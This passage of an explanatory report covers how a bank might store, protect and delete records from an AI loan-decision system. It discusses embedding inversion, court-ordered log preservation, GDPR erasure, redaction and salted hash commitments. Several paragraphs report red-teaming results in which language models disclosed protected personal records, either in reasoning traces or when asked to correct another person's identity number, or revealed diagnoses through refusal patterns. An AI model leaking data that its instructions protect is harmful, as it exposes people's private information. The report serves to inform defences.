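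Newer models have the same problem. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, put three invented people's records in the system prompts of assistants for hospitals, tax offices and similar services. The instructions allowed the logged-in user to see only their own record. In four model families that can reason before answering, 3 to 49% of complete replies revealed protected data only in the reasoning trace. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely revealed any in its answers, but half of its replies revealed some when the traces were included. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

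Most of these models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records. A bank that searches its traces for a German phrase to delete could therefore miss the English translation.

Most of what a trace repeats is already in the prompt, so the duplication does little harm as long as both have the same protection. It does more harm if the trace also goes to a developer's dashboard or a monitoring company. The bank should give the trace the same access restrictions and deletion date as the prompt.

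Masking the trace before the model answers is worse than masking it afterwards. When Green and colleagues masked it beforehand, the models withheld private information slightly more often, by about 3 percentage points on average, but shared appropriate information about 8 points less often. In a loan case, this could change the decision. The bank can avoid the problem by storing the trace unchanged and masking only the copies it gives out.

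### Recovering text from a search index

Search software that finds passages by meaning converts each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers. A bank might delete an applicant's documents but leave their embeddings in the search index, assuming that nobody can read them.

Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that this assumption is unsafe. Their program guesses the original text, compares the guess's embedding with the stored one and revises the guess. In their best result, they recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026). Thirty-two tokens are about 24 words, which is enough for a name, a diagnosis and a date. Longer passages are harder to recover word for word.

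Later attacks need less access. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) cites some that need only a substitute for the embedding model, a few leaked texts with their embeddings, or the ability to send queries. The paper also extends the attack to indexes of page images, which a bank might use for scanned payslips.

Adding random noise to the embeddings makes recovery harder, but too much makes the search less accurate. Another proposed defence multiplies every embedding by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can easily undo this. For example, if the embedding is (3, 4) and the secret number is 7, the stored version is (21, 28). Dividing either one by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). It is safer to restrict access to embeddings of applicants' documents and delete them with the text.

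### When a court demands the logs

American courts generally treat prompts, outputs and logs like emails, according to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026). A company may have to hand over relevant records even if another company stores them, as long as it can retrieve them. Once it has a duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, it must stop deleting those records.

A lawsuit can prevent a company from deleting personal records. The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright in December 2023 and wanted to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Katten notes that the order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. As a result, people who had nothing to do with the case could not have their deleted conversations erased,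 including any about an illness.

The duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. The company says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it restored users' control over their chats.

By then the news organisations had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Judge Wang refused because the others could also be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use.

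District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order were sufficient safeguards. He also noted that users had submitted their conversations voluntarily. That last point applies less well to loan applicants, who can't get a loan without handing over financial documents.

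In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The news organisations filed a motion for sanctions in July, alleging that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations, some of them after the May 2025 order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI denies violating the order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). News coverage up to November mentions no ruling on the motion. The copyright case was still awaiting a decision on 2 November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

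A bank's provider could face a similar order in a dispute unrelated to lending. If the bank promises applicants that their data will be deleted on a fixed date, it should also tell them that a legal hold could delay deletion.

Logs can also leak by accident. In January 2025, the security company Wiz reported finding a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million lines of logs, including readable chats and secret keys. DeepSeek, an AI company, closed the database after Wiz contacted it. An attacker who found a similar database of loan decisions would get each applicant's financial details already gathered into one file.

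### Erasure requests and the duty to keep evidence

The GDPR limits how organisations may use personal data and how long they may keep it. A bank that stores prompts to explain its decisions can't assume it may also use those prompts to train its next model.

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation to erase their data, but the organisation may keep data that EU or national law requires it to keep, or that it needs for legal claims. So a European lender could refuse to erase a decision record during a legal retention period, but would probably have to erase an engineer's test set made from the same prompts. An American court order does not create an obligation under EU law, so a company that kept European users' data because of one would probably have to rely on the exception for legal claims. Regulators might dispute how much that exception covers.

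An applicant who needs a record for a legal claim can also ask the bank, under Article 18, to keep it past its planned deletion date. The applicant has to know that date to ask in time, so the bank should include it in the denial letter.

An applicant who asks for access under Article 15 may receive the sentence about a chronic illness and demand its removal. If the bank rewrote the trace, it would destroy evidence of what the model generated. In *Nowak*, the Court held that the accuracy of data depends on its purpose, and that a candidate can't use the right to correction to change wrong exam answers. Similarly, the bank could keep the sentence as an accurate record of the model's output and attach a note that the applicant is not ill. It should also make sure nobody uses the sentence in a new decision. If the same record names the applicant's brother, the bank may need to mask his name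 in the applicant's copy, because access must not harm other people's rights.

### Copies that the provider keeps

The provider may keep its own copy of each prompt and answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have commonly kept business customers' prompts and answers for up to about 30 days, partly to detect misuse. Under a zero data retention contract, the provider agrees not to store this text once it has processed the request. These contracts have exceptions, and they may not cover features that need storage, such as conversation histories kept on the provider's servers.

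Such a contract can keep a customer's data out of someone else's lawsuit. OpenAI said in June 2025 that the preservation order didn't affect customers who used its API with zero data retention, because it had no logs from them to preserve.

But the provider then can't replace a record that the bank failed to save, for example because the bank's software crashed after the answer arrived and before it stored the trace. Ordinary retention wouldn't help much either, because a 30-day log would be deleted long before an applicant complained in the eighth month. News Plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all the logs from its programming interface. A bank should therefore treat its own copy as the only one.

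Zero data retention doesn't cover other places the text may end up, such as the bank's backups, its search index or a monitoring company's servers.

### What each protection costs the explanation

Redaction permanently hides parts of a text. An automatic tool that hides every number would turn "44%, above the 43% limit" into "[hidden], above the [hidden] limit", and nobody could find the error. Similarly, according to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI first produced its 20 million conversations with more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation, and Judge Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version five weeks later. The bank should redact only copies and have someone check that each copy still shows the rule and the figures it was applied to.

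Redaction can also remove too little, because someone's employer, village and income might still identify them after their name is gone. OpenAI (2025) cited Paul Ohm's 2010 article on the "surprising failure of anonymization" in its brief objecting to producing the conversations.

Pseudonyms preserve more of the explanation. The bank replaces the applicant's name with a code such as "Applicant 7F3" and the brother's with "Relative 2", and keeps the list that links codes to names in a separate system. A reviewer can still see that the same relative made three payments. The file remains personal data for the bank because the bank holds the list. The tester has to restore the real names before a replay, because a name can affect the model's output.

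Encryption can make deletion easier. The bank encrypts each applicant's record with a separate key and destroys the key on the deletion date. Every copy encrypted with that key becomes unreadable, including old backups that would be difficult to edit. This works only if the bank destroys every copy of the key, and it doesn't remove text that someone has pasted into an email. The GDPR has no rule on whether destroying a key counts as erasure, so the bank should also delete the encrypted text where it can.

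The bank loses the whole explanation if it destroys the key by mistake, so its software must check for legal holds before destroying a key. The bank also has to store shared policy passages outside the applicants' encrypted records. If the applicant's brother asks the bank to erase his own details, it can't destroy the key without losing everything about the applicant. Encrypting the brother's details with a second key would solve this, but only if the software recognises them as his when it saves the prompt.

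Restricting access to the records preserves all the evidence in them, but it slows people down. A reviewer might have to request permission, give a reason and wait for a colleague to approve the request. The system should log each time anyone opens a record, and someone has to read those logs.

The bank may want to let staff search the records through a language model. Telling the model to keep some records confidential would not be enough. Otroshi Shahreza gave models a wrong identity number for another person and asked them to correct it. The two Apertus models, open models from Switzerland, disclosed protected data in 95% and 96% of these requests. Google's Gemma 4 models almost never did, but when asked whether the other person was older than the user, the larger one answered correctly 96% of the time.

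Even a refusal to answer can reveal private information. When asked whether a person had a mental health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of those who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those who didn't. A filter that searches for names and numbers would miss both refusals and one-word answers. The bank's software should instead check which records the employee may see and give the model only those.

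### Why a plain hash can reveal a deleted number

If the bank deletes an applicant's nine-digit identity number but keeps its hash, anyone who has the hash can still recover the number. They can't calculate backwards from the hash, but there are only a billion possible numbers, so a computer that tests 10 million a second can hash them all in 100 seconds and see which one matches.

The same attack can work on a whole prompt. Suppose a former employee has every part of the prompt except the applicant's monthly income. If the income is a whole number of dollars up to $20,000, the employee can find it in about 20,000 guesses. The hash chain that protects the log against tampering could therefore reveal data that the bank thought it had deleted.

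The remedy is to add a salt, a long random number, before hashing. With m for the text, r for the salt and H for the hash function, the log stores only:

c = H(r, m)

The result is called a commitment because the bank can't later find a different text and salt that give the same c. If the salt r is 256 bits long and secret, an attacker has no practical way to test guesses against c. The bank keeps r with the encrypted text and destroys both together. If it kept r next to c, an attacker could again test every identity number in 100 seconds.

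After the deletion, the chain of commitments still shows that the log had an entry at that position and that nobody has altered it since, but no longer shows what the entry contained. Anyone else who has kept the text and its salt can still recalculate c and prove that their copy matches what the bank logged.

Salts also give identical passages different commitments, so the bank can't use the commitments to find every prompt that contained the old manual. It should therefore keep ordinary hashes for policy passages, which contain no personal data, and use commitments for everything about a person.

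### Access and deletion in the loan case

The table shows one way to divide access to the loan record, and what the bank would have left after the deletion date.

| Field | Who may open it before the deletion date | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and identity number | Staff who write to the applicant; the tester during a replay | Nothing |
| Application and bank statement | The complaint reviewer; the officer who reconsiders the loan | Nothing |
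| Full prompt, trace and raw output | The complaint reviewer; the tester | Nothing |
| Policy passages | Reviewers and engineers | The text and the dates it was in force |
| Template, index and model versions | Reviewers and engineers | The version history |
| The loan officer's actions | The complaint reviewer; the officer's manager | Nothing |
| Commitments | Auditors | The commitments, without their salts |
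| Log of who opened the record | Privacy and security staff | Entries still within their own retention period |

An engineer investigating why the old manual was still in the index needs only the policy passages, the index version and the list of retrieved policy documents, not the applicant's income. The applicant can receive a copy of their own data with other people's details masked, and a court or regulator may be entitled to more.

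If the bank has kept monthly counts of denials that involved the 43% passage, it can still report them after the deletion date, but it can no longer tell whether this applicant's denial was one of them. It should avoid daily counts, because on a day with only one denial the count would describe one person.

The applicant may still be able to prove what happened if the bank made a separate commitment for each part of the record and gave them a copy with the salts for the unmasked parts. Years later, they can show that the page with the 43% limit is the one the bank logged on the day of the denial, while the brother's name stays hidden. They would also need the bank's old commitments and an outside copy of the chain's latest hash to check them against.
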